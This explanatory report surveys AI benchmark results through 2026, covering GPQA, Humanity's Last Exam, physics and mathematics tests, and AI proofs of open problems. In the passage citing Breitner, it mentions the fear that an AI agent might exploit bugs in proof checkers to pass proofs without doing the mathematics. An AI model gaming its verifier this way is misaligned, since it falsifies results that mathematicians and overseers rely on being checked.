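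Another apparent gap between AI and people comes from missing test results. Stanford HAI reports that, as of 2025, no model had reached the human baseline of 74.4% on Video-MMMU, which asks questions about educational videos. The best score on its chart, 66%, is from a small open model. The chart includes GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro but none of the frontier models of late 2025, so it cannot show how far AI was behind people by then.

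FigQA consists of questions about complex figures from biology papers, on which human experts score 77%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% on its own, but 78.3% with a simple tool that let it crop a figure and examine one part at a time. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had scored 56.6% without the tool and 69.4% with it, so the newer model improved mainly in how well it used the tool.

### One model on four tests

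The results for Claude Opus 4.6 from early 2026 show how uneven a single model's abilities can be:

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | People |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level questions) | 83.9% | 76.2% to 88.6% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 72.7% | 72.4% |
| FigQA (scientific figures), without cropping | 58.0% | 77% |
| FigQA, with cropping | 78.3% | 77% |
| ClockBench (analogue clocks) | 8.9% | 90.7% |

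A model that matched computer science students at operating a computer misread ten clocks out of eleven. Progress was general in that better language models raised scores on many visual tests at once, because those tests draw on the same knowledge and reasoning. But abilities did not all rise together. Tasks that depend on fine visual detail also needed sharper input, better tools or better encoders, which arrived at different times. The date when AI passes people on one visual test is therefore a poor guide to when it will pass them on another, even one that looks easier.

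The same evidence gives little reason to think that the tasks where models lag are beyond current methods. The best ClockBench score almost quadrupled between the first results in 2025 and March 2026. ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find small buttons and icons in detailed screenshots of professional software. OpenAI's score on it rose from 76.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 92.7% with GPT-6 Astra, its next major model.

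## Graduate science questions and the arrival of reasoning models

A model can get an MMMU question wrong because it misread the picture or because it does not know the science, and the score does not distinguish between the two. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), which David Rein and colleagues published in November 2023, has no pictures. It consists of 448 four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

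### Questions that a web search does not answer

Experts wrote the questions in their own fields. Other experts in the same field then answered them, which tested whether specialists could agree on an answer. Skilled non-experts also tried the questions, with full access to the web and more than half an hour for each. They were PhD candidates in other fields, according to From the New World, a blog that criticises the way companies use the test. LabIndex, an unofficial index of benchmarks, lists the human scores, which the table sets beside GPT-4's score at publication:

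| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% |
| Non-experts with web access | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 39% |
| Experts | 65% |
| Experts, not counting mistakes that were clear in hindsight | 74% |

Even with web access, the non-experts beat random guessing by only nine points. But the experts also missed about a third of the questions, and some of those were probably faulty or unclear. Rein's team therefore picked a cleaner and harder subset of 198 questions, GPQA Diamond. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the expert validators answered each of these questions correctly, and at most one of three non-experts did. Nearly all later scores are for Diamond.

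### From 31% to 96%

The best scores on Diamond rose quickly. The figures up to July 2025 come from tests by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress:

| Model release | Model | Score on Diamond | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 31% | Epoch AI |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% | Epoch AI |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | Epoch AI |
| December 2024 | o1 | 77% | Epoch AI |
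| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | Epoch AI |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% | Epoch AI |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | Vals AI |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 95.5% | Vals AI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | Artificial Analysis |

The last score is from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* and means GPT-6 Astra missed about seven questions. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it is saturated.

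Some of those seven misses may be due to faulty questions. LabIndex cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 8% of the questions, or 16, may be invalid. A system that answered every valid question correctly and guessed on the other 16 would average about 94%. GPT-6 Astra scored higher, so either fewer questions are invalid or most of the invalid ones still have a most plausible option, which a good model will pick.

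### Which experts to compare with

The AI Index uses a human baseline of 81.2%, the expert validators' score on the Diamond questions. This probably overstates what experts can do, because Rein's team chose those questions partly based on whether the validators had answered them correctly. The 65% figure is probably too low for this purpose, since it includes all the questions the team left out of Diamond.

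A fairer figure comes from people who had no part in the selection. OpenAI recruited experts with PhDs to take Diamond, and they scored just under 70%, according to a news report that Human Progress quotes. (The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives the baseline as 69.7%, though it credits the figure to the original paper.)

| Expert score | Whose score it is | First model above it, by developers' figures | First model above it, by Epoch AI's tests |
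|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Validators, all questions | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
| 69.7% | OpenAI's recruits, Diamond | o1-preview, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
| 74% | Validators, all questions, clear mistakes left out | o1, September 2024 | o1, December 2024 |
| 81.2% | Validators, Diamond | o3, late 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 |

Within either column, using the highest expert score instead of the lowest delays the crossing by about three months. Changing the tester as well produces the longest delay. In Vals AI's tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.8%, just short of the highest expert score of 81.2%. The first model to pass it was o3, released in April 2025, seven months after o1-preview. The released o3 was also weaker than the version OpenAI had announced, scoring 84.1% with Vals AI and 82% with Epoch AI rather than 87.7%.

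As on ImageNet, these shifts are small because scores were rising fast. Between GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which at 57% was the best model without long reasoning in September 2024, scores rose by less than two points a month. At that rate, moving from the lowest expert score to the highest, a gap of 16 points, would have taken about nine months.

The columns differ for September 2024 because Epoch AI measured 50% for o1-preview, while OpenAI reported 73.3%. A fault in Epoch AI's test of that model seems more likely than an inflated claim by OpenAI, because the two organisations nearly agree on o1, and most of the developers' reported scores that Epoch AI compared with its own were close. For DeepSeek-R1, for example, the developer reported 71.5% and Epoch AI measured 71.7%. With 198 questions, a score near 70% has a standard error of about three points, so nobody can say with confidence that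 o1-preview did better than the people OpenAI recruited for comparison.

### How a reasoning model works

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) reported that o1 scored 77.3% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 50.6% for GPT-4o, the company's earlier model. o1 scored higher because of how OpenAI trained it to answer.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each. If it has to name an option at once, all its work must fit into the computation for a single token. If it writes out its working first, it can use each step as input for the next. One Diamond question gives two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which energy difference would let a physicist tell them apart. A worked answer could run like this:

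1. A short-lived state has a blurred energy, and the width of the blur is about ħ ÷ lifetime, where ħ is about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ electronvolt-seconds.
2. For the state that lasts 10⁻⁹ seconds, the width is about 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ electronvolts. The other state lasts ten times as long, so its width is a tenth of that.
3. The difference must be clearly larger than the wider blur. The options are 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁸, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹¹ electronvolts, so only 10⁻⁴ works.

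Earlier models could also write out steps when asked, but they lacked training that rewarded good steps, which reinforcement learning provides. The model attempts a problem with a known answer several times, a program checks the final answers, and training adjusts the network to make the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to write out a solution or grade the steps. According to OpenAI, o1 learned this way to notice and correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones, and try a different approach when one was failing.

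OpenAI did not publish its algorithm, but DeepSeek did. DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025, used a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). GRPO compares attempts at the same problem with one another, so it does not need a second network to judge them, as Stanford HAI notes. Each attempt *i* gets a reward *rᵢ*, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the method then computes its advantage:

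*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the two correct attempts more likely and those of the other six less likely. If all eight attempts are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

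The method needs answers that a program can check, which is why it took hold first in mathematics, programming and the more mathematical sciences. OpenAI's breakdown of Diamond by subject fits this:

| Subject | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 |
| Chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 |
| Biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 |

From the New World argues that GPQA tests specialised knowledge and that companies are wrong to present it as a test of reasoning. That may be fair for biology, but it does not explain the physics result, because o1 did not have vastly more knowledge than GPT-4o. On MMLU, which mostly tests knowledge, o1 scored 90.8% and GPT-4o scored 88.0%. Much of the physics gain must therefore have come from using knowledge better. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, suggested at the time that o1 would be most reliable on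 tasks whose intermediate steps resembled those in its training.

### Accuracy against computation

OpenAI released o1 with two charts plotting its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition against computation. One shows the effect of more reinforcement learning, and the other shows the effect of more time spent on each answer. Accuracy rises smoothly in both, but the computation is on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the computation.

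DeepSeek's clearest training result comes from R1-Zero, an experimental version of R1 that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating worked examples. Its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, according to *Reasoning Models*, Socratic Tutor's study notes on the method. R1-Zero scored 73.3% on GPQA, four points below o1. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added several thousand long worked examples at the start of training, mainly to make the reasoning readable.

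A cruder way to spend more computation on a question is to let the model answer it 64 times and take the most common answer. OpenAI reported results with and without this:

| Model and test | One answer | Most common of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AIME | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1, AIME | 74.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4o, GPQA Diamond | 50.6% | 56.1% |
| o1, GPQA Diamond | 77.3% | 78.0% |

For o1, voting across 64 attempts, which takes 64 times as much computation, added nine points in mathematics and less than one in science. Voting removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next, but it cannot supply a missing fact, and a model that lacks one will tend to choose the same wrong option each time.

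Longer reasoning helps more than voting does. Some later models let users switch it on or off, and Vals AI tested several of them both ways:

| Model | Reasoning off | Tokens per question | Reasoning on | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.4% | 1,760 | 75.3% | 13,570 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.5% | 1,960 | 85.9% | 10,490 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 62.1% | 2,880 | 85.4% | 6,770 |

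Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was an exception, scoring five points lower with reasoning on. But it used about 6,300 tokens either way, so the setting hardly changed how much it wrote.

Reasoning settings are easy to overlook when comparing scores. GPT-5.1 scored 65.2% when the UK AI Security Institute tested it, which would put it behind o1, and 86.6% when Vals AI did. It was probably running with little or no reasoning in the institute's test, because it finished all 198 questions in two minutes, while Gemini 3 Pro took 70 minutes.

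After 2024, though, scores on Diamond rose mostly without longer answers. In Vals AI's tests, o1 used about 5,000 tokens per question and scored 73.2%, while GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, used slightly fewer and scored 95.2%. A token can take more computation in one model than in another, so token counts are an inexact measure of effort. Still, better training must account for most of the 22-point gain.

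### Humanity's Last Exam

As scores on GPQA neared the maximum, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company, made a much harder test of academic knowledge. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) presented it in January 2025 in *Humanity’s Last Exam*. The final version has 2,500 public questions from dozens of subjects, some with pictures. The organisers keep a further set private to detect models that have memorised the public ones. Riemer and Peter (2026) give examples in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, such as translating Palmyrene script from a Roman tombstone or counting the paired tendons supported by a certain hummingbird bone.

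*Humanity's Last Exam* tested each submitted question on the leading models of the time and rejected those the models could answer. This guaranteed low initial scores, which are therefore weak evidence of how far AI was behind people. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from under 10% to 38.3% in a year. In Artificial Analysis' results for the exam, Claude Fable 5 leads with 55.5%, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 54.9%.

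Scores from different leaderboards often cannot be compared. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* points out that some allow web search and other tools while others do not, and that some mix results for the full exam with results for only the questions without pictures. There is also no obvious point at which AI could be said to have surpassed people on the exam. The AI Index leaves it off its chart comparing AI with human baselines, and a human baseline would be hard to choose because the questions cover subjects as different as Palmyrene and hummingbird anatomy, and hardly anyone knows both.

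The answer key is a more serious problem. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, estimated in July 2025 that published research contradicts the official answers to about 29% of the text-only biology and chemistry questions. It partly blamed the review process, which did not require reviewers to verify an answer's justification if this would take more than five minutes. The exam's organisers confirmed some errors and said they would keep revising the questions.

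Rejecting questions that models answer correctly makes this problem worse. Suppose that experts submit 1,000 questions, that 30 have a wrong answer key, and that models correctly answer 90% of the other 970. The filter removes 873 sound questions and leaves 97. Nearly all of the 30 faulty questions survive, because correct answers to them are marked wrong. The share of questions with wrong keys rises from 3% to about 24%. Wrong labels were similarly concentrated among the hardest ImageNet photographs.

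Biology and chemistry make up less than a fifth of the exam, so errors at the rate FutureHouse found would lower the highest fair score by only about five points if the other subjects had no errors. But those subjects may also contain errors, and it is hard to know how much of the remaining 45% any model could answer correctly. Artificial Analysis now also runs HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning.

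### Unpublished physics calculations

Multiple-choice questions allow guessing, and models may have seen public questions in training. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) avoided both weaknesses by using 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each answer is a number or a series of numbers that nobody could plausibly guess. A leading expert in the right speciality would typically need about a day or less to solve a problem, and experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

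Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed the conditions. One problem is to calculate when information begins to emerge from a certain kind of black hole. A published paper solves a similar problem in five dimensions, but this one is in four. A solver must find the paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that solves them numerically without failing at points where the equations break down. One of the original paper's authors took about a day to do this. Unlike the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, Chandra and colleagues kept problems that AI could solve, so the set is closer to a sample of real calculations than to a list of known weaknesses.

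They tested five agents, meaning models with software that lets them run programs and, in one version of the test, search the web:

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without | Cost per problem with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
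| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | not comparable |

GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the specialists checked these, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and the corrected solutions showed that GPT-6 Astra's answers were right. The specialists may have looked hardest where the model disagreed with them, which can only raise its score. But the answers are so hard to guess that a wrong calculation would hardly ever match a corrected one by chance.

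Every model failed one problem, which gives a curve and asks for a differential equation that produces it. Weaker models also made mistakes that a specialist would have spotted, such as using the five-dimensional formulas unchanged in four dimensions.

Most agents did about as well without web access, even on problems that depend on formulas from particular papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. The answers were unpublished, so this is not contamination in the usual sense. However, some specialists had used AI tools to work out their solutions, and the answers may have leaked that way.

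A year and a half earlier, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (2025) had tested o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 on 57 new physics problems, and the models failed to solve most of the research-level ones. The two sets of problems differ, so the scores do not give a rate of progress. But the change is far too large for a difference in difficulty to explain, particularly as Chandra and colleagues judge their problems to be harder on average than those in earlier collections.

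Each agent attempted the set only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. No group of physicists attempted the same problems for comparison, and the expert times are estimates. When Chandra and colleagues write that the best agents now match world experts at calculation, they are comparing the agents with the people who set the problems, each working in a narrow speciality. No single physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the 50 problems.

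Researchers have to decide what to calculate before there is a number to check. Chandra and colleagues found current agents poor at this. When asked for new problems, the agents fixed on details that a physicist would find dull, and they seldom replaced an intractable problem with a simpler one that was just as interesting, as a good researcher would. These are impressions from the team's own work, not measurements, but they help explain why, as of October 2026, agents working alone had produced no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics, though they had already solved important open problems in mathematics.

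## Mathematics: from competition problems to open problems

In 2021 the best AI model solved about one in fifteen school competition problems. By the end of 2026, AI had settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

### Competition problems with one right answer

The MATH benchmark, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021, has 12,500 problems from American school competitions. Each has a short final answer, such as a fraction, and a program compares the model's answer with the key.

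| Date | System | Score on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Best model at publication | 6.9% |
| June 2022 | Minerva (Google) | 50.3% |
| August 2023 | GPT-4, running and checking its own code | 84.3% |
| September 2024 | o1 | 94.8% |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | 97.9% |

The last two scores are for a subset of 500 problems. By then the test was saturated.

The human baseline of 90% comes from very little data. Hendrycks's team gave a few people 20 problems each. A three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved 18 and missed the other two because of arithmetic errors. A doctoral student in computer science who did not much like mathematics solved 8. With only 20 problems, the medallist's true rate could be from about 68% to 99%. AI passed the student's score in 2022. It passed the medallist's in May 2024 if one counts a version of Google's Gemini that chose among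 256 attempts, or in September 2024 with o1 if one counts only single attempts. AI therefore took a little over two years to get from the student's score to the medallist's, at least on problems with short answers.

AIME (the American Invitational Mathematics Examination) is harder. Only students who do well in an earlier round may enter, and a typical entrant solves five or six of the 15 problems in three hours. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so guessing is almost useless. The organisers write new problems each year, which gives researchers a regular supply of questions that cannot have been in older models' training data.

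GPT-4o solved about a tenth of the 2024 AIME problems and o1 about three quarters. On the 2025 problems, OpenAI reported 88.9% for o3 in April 2025, 94.6% for GPT-5 in August and 100% for GPT-5.2 in December. AIME went from very hard for models to saturated in about 15 months, and most of the gain came between GPT-4o and o1.

### From formal proofs to ordinary ones at the Olympiad

MATH and AIME score only final answers, so a right answer reached through faulty reasoning still gets credit. The International Mathematical Olympiad requires complete proofs. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day. Each problem is worth up to seven points, for a maximum of 42.

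In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which together earned 28 points. This was a silver-medal score, one point below gold. AlphaProof worked in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check:

1. People translated each problem from English into Lean.
2. A neural network proposed possible next steps in a proof, and a search program explored the most promising sequences.
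3. Lean rejected every step that did not follow from the earlier ones.
4. AlphaProof trained further on the proofs it found, including proofs of simpler variants of the problem it was stuck on.

The systems solved four problems completely and made no progress on the other two, both in combinatorics. One solution took minutes, but others took up to three days, far longer than contestants get.

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 points, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. That was exactly the gold threshold, which about one contestant in ten reached. Both companies used general reasoning models that read the problems and wrote proofs in ordinary language, with no translation, within the contest's time limit. Human graders had to judge the proofs, because a prose proof can contain a gap that Lean would have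 caught.

The score rose by only one problem, but the change was much larger than that suggests. The earlier system needed human translators and up to three days, while the later models worked from the same exam paper as the students and in the same time.

In July 2026 a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, became the first AI system to earn all 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad. *IA alcança humanos e gabarita Olimpíada Internacional de Matemática* (2026), an AFP report in Estado de Minas, describes this as AI catching up with humans. That description fits, because a few teenagers get full marks in most years (five did in 2025) and an AI system cannot score higher than they do.

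### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath to leave models more room to improve than earlier benchmarks did. Mathematicians wrote new problems whose answers a program can check but nobody could plausibly guess. According to Our World in Data (2026), the benchmark originally had 350 problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. The 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate to early-career researcher level, and the 50 in Tier 4 are harder. Models may write and run Python programs, and they get no credit for partly correct answers. Only 12 of the problems are public.

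In November 2024 the best models solved under 2% of the problems then in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. A month later OpenAI reported about 25% for o3, but Epoch AI measured only about 10% for the version OpenAI released in April 2025. OpenAI had paid for the original problems and had access to most of them, which Epoch AI disclosed only after the o3 announcement.

Tier 4 followed in July 2025. On the day Tier 4 was announced, the best model was o4-mini with 6.25% (3 of the 48 private problems), according to *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page on the forecasting site Manifold. By late April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro led DataLearnerAI's *FrontierMath* table with 39.6% (19 of 48).

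Those scores come from a flawed version of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected or removed 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 (123 corrected, 5 removed) and 38% of those in Tier 4 (12 corrected, 7 removed), according to the change log of its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Some corrections may have changed only the wording, but wrong answer keys had probably lowered the earlier scores. Those scores are not directly comparable with scores on the corrected test, which has 338 problems.

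The April record is also almost certainly far below what the best models could do by December. In between, OpenAI and Anthropic used unreleased models to solve problems that nobody could have put in FrontierMath, because no answer key existed. (Epoch AI keeps a separate collection of such questions, which systems-analysis.ru, a wiki, describes as judged by specialists and purpose-built checking programs.)

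### Why an open problem needs no human baseline

An open problem provides a human baseline without anyone having to decide which people to test or how long to give them. If mathematicians have tried to solve it for decades and failed, the human score is zero, even for the best specialists with unlimited time. An AI system passes that baseline if it produces the first correct solution.

This holds only if the problem really was open and people had tried to solve it. Many of the questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind had attracted little attention, and some already had published answers. Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems and found 14 of them in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). There is little doubt that the famous problems below were open and that people had tried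 to solve them.

A list of solved problems also leaves out failures, which every benchmark counts. It shows that AI can do research mathematics at the highest level, but not how often it succeeds on a typical question.

### What it means for Lean to accept a proof

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking, and the result does not depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone understands it.

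AI-written Lean code can still mislead readers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, lists four questions to ask about such code: whether the formal statement matches the theorem in ordinary language, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it could depend on a fault in Lean's kernel.

The first question is easy to get wrong. Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ*. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, though it would not accept a proof of it. For more advanced theorems, someone may have to read thousands of lines of definitions alone.

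Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers by 2026, and that some people feared an AI agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had not seen an agent do this unprompted. Lean's developers responded by encouraging many independent checkers. Breitner wrote one of these, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem.

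### The open problems of autumn 2026

OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28, 2026. By September 21, the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, along with more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*. The company published 722 papers on October 6.

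One of them proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. A unique game is a puzzle on a network in which every point must get one of *k* colours. Each link has a rule that pairs up the colours, so the colour at one end determines the colour at the other. If some colouring satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by choosing a colour for one point, following the links, and starting again with another colour if a rule fails. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard even to tell puzzles in which nearly all, but not all, of the rules can hold at once from puzzles in which hardly any can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

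This matters because the difficulty carries over to many practical problems. One is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing any more is NP-hard.

According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found the paper horribly written but its central construction completely new, "some alien craziness" unlike the codes that specialists had been using. The proof has a Lean certificate. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three human researchers hurried to publish a milestone of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

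The rest of the release varied in quality. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers, none of which had come with Lean code, because of a sign error. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result, though OpenAI had never said it would.

OpenAI followed on November 24 with a result in linear programming. Linear programming means finding the best value of a quantity, such as profit, under limits such as available machine hours, when every relationship is a straight line. Efficient methods had existed since 1979, but the number of steps they needed grew with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and limits. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (November 2026), calls finding such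 an algorithm one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

The Riemann hypothesis had been settled four days earlier. It concerns the zeta function, which starts from the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and extends to nearly all complex numbers *s*. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at infinitely many other points. Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the others have real part ½. If he was right, the usual estimate of the number of primes up to *x* is never wrong by much more than √*x*.

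In August, an unreleased version of Claude raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a full proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof written with Claude.

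The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of about 17 million lines of Lean. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that there is no ordinary paper because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Novaknown describes an outline by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo, in which the argument applies a construction called a theta lift *m* times. The gain grows in proportion to *m* and the error in proportion to *m*². Keeping the error within the permitted limit allows about √*x* lifts, and dividing by that number produces the exponent ½.

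Within a day, the community that maintains Lean had answered all four of Buzzard's questions. Experts had already vetted the formal statement as part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses full confidence that the proof is correct, but nobody yet understands why it works.

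By Alpöge's account, this took about six weeks of joint work with Claude, in which Alpöge steered towards the right setting and Claude did much of the final work. Most of OpenAI's October results, by contrast, came from a single prompt.

P versus NP, perhaps the most important question in computer science, was still open on December 3, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture* (2026). It asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Until someone answers it, even the Unique Games proof can't rule out a fast algorithm, because an NP-hard problem is certain to lack one only if the answer is no.

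### The invariant subspace problem

On December 2, Anthropic released a five-page paper by an internal Claude model. Antipov (2026) contrasted those five pages with a century of research in the headline *5 страниц против столетия исследований*. The paper is a good case to work through because the question needs little mathematical machinery.

The setting is the space ℓ², which consists of all infinite sequences of complex numbers *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, …) for which |*x*₁|² + |*x*₂|² + … is finite. It is the standard example of a separable, infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space in which lengths and angles behave much as in ordinary geometry. A bounded linear operator *T* turns each sequence into another, respects addition and scaling, and never stretches a sequence by more than some fixed factor. A subspace is invariant if *T* sends everything in it back into it. The problem asks whether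 every such *T* has a closed invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, zero and the whole space. (Closed means that the subspace contains the limits of its own sequences of vectors.)

In finite dimensions the answer is yes, because every square matrix *T* of complex numbers has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector *v* with *Tv* = *λv* for some number *λ*, and the line through *v* is invariant. In ℓ² an operator may have no eigenvectors. One example is the shift, which sends (*x*₁, *x*₂, …) to (0, *x*₁, *x*₂, …). But the sequences that begin with 0 still form an invariant subspace for the shift.

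A counterexample has to rule out every such subspace, and there is a useful way to restate this:

1. Take any nonzero vector *x* and apply *T* repeatedly to get *x*, *Tx*, *T*²*x* and so on.
2. Form all finite combinations of these vectors, such as 3*x* − 2*T*²*x*, and add their limits. The result is the smallest closed invariant subspace that contains *x*.
3. If *T* has only the trivial invariant subspaces, this must be the whole space.

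So *T* is a counterexample exactly when, for every nonzero starting vector *x*, the combinations come arbitrarily close to every vector in ℓ². The shift is not a counterexample, because if *x* is (0, 1, 0, 0, …), every combination has 0 in the first place and never gets close to (1, 0, 0, …).

Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators with this property in the 1970s and 1980s, but on Banach spaces, a broader class in which angles need not be defined. The Hilbert-space case remained open, and in 2023 Enflo posted a preprint arguing that the answer there was yes. Claude's paper shows that the answer is no by constructing an operator on ℓ² with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) includes an explanation for children that describes the operator as built from stacked blocks that shift.

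This counterexample needs a proof because the property has to hold for infinitely many starting vectors, so it can't be confirmed by plugging it in, as a counterexample to a claim about whole numbers can. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument, and the company published a Lean version with it. Go Check Yourself, an outside auditing project, then rebuilt that version in isolation and traced every definition in the statement back to Mathlib. This ruled out the most likely trick, a theorem that was actually about Banach spaces and so repeated Enflo and Read's work. The auditors found none of the placeholders that Lean permits for missing steps, and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. Three separate checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

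### Why mathematics moved so fast

Reinforcement learning suits mathematics because programs can check the answers. A proof checker works without an answer key, so a model can train on statements that nobody has proved.

Checking also changes what a model can achieve by trying repeatedly. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

P(at least one success in *N* attempts) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

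If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one correct proof, which the checker can then identify. Without a checker, the correct proof would be hard to find among thousands of wrong ones. Taking the most common answer would not help, because the right answer would be rare.

Long proofs benefit most from being checked in Lean. An author who made only one mistake per million lines would leave about 17 in a proof the length of Alpöge's, and any one of them could invalidate it. Lean checks each piece as it is written, so errors do not accumulate.

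Automatic checking can explain only part of this progress. The gold-medal proofs of 2025 were written in ordinary prose, and more than half of OpenAI's October papers had no Lean code. The reasoning skills that models learned on checkable problems evidently carried over to arguments that only people could grade. Mathematics also needs no laboratory, so a model can test its ideas immediately.

Clear explanation has no comparable checker. Moshkovitz could not get through the Unique Games paper without help from another AI model.

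## The ARC-AGI puzzles and how long tests last

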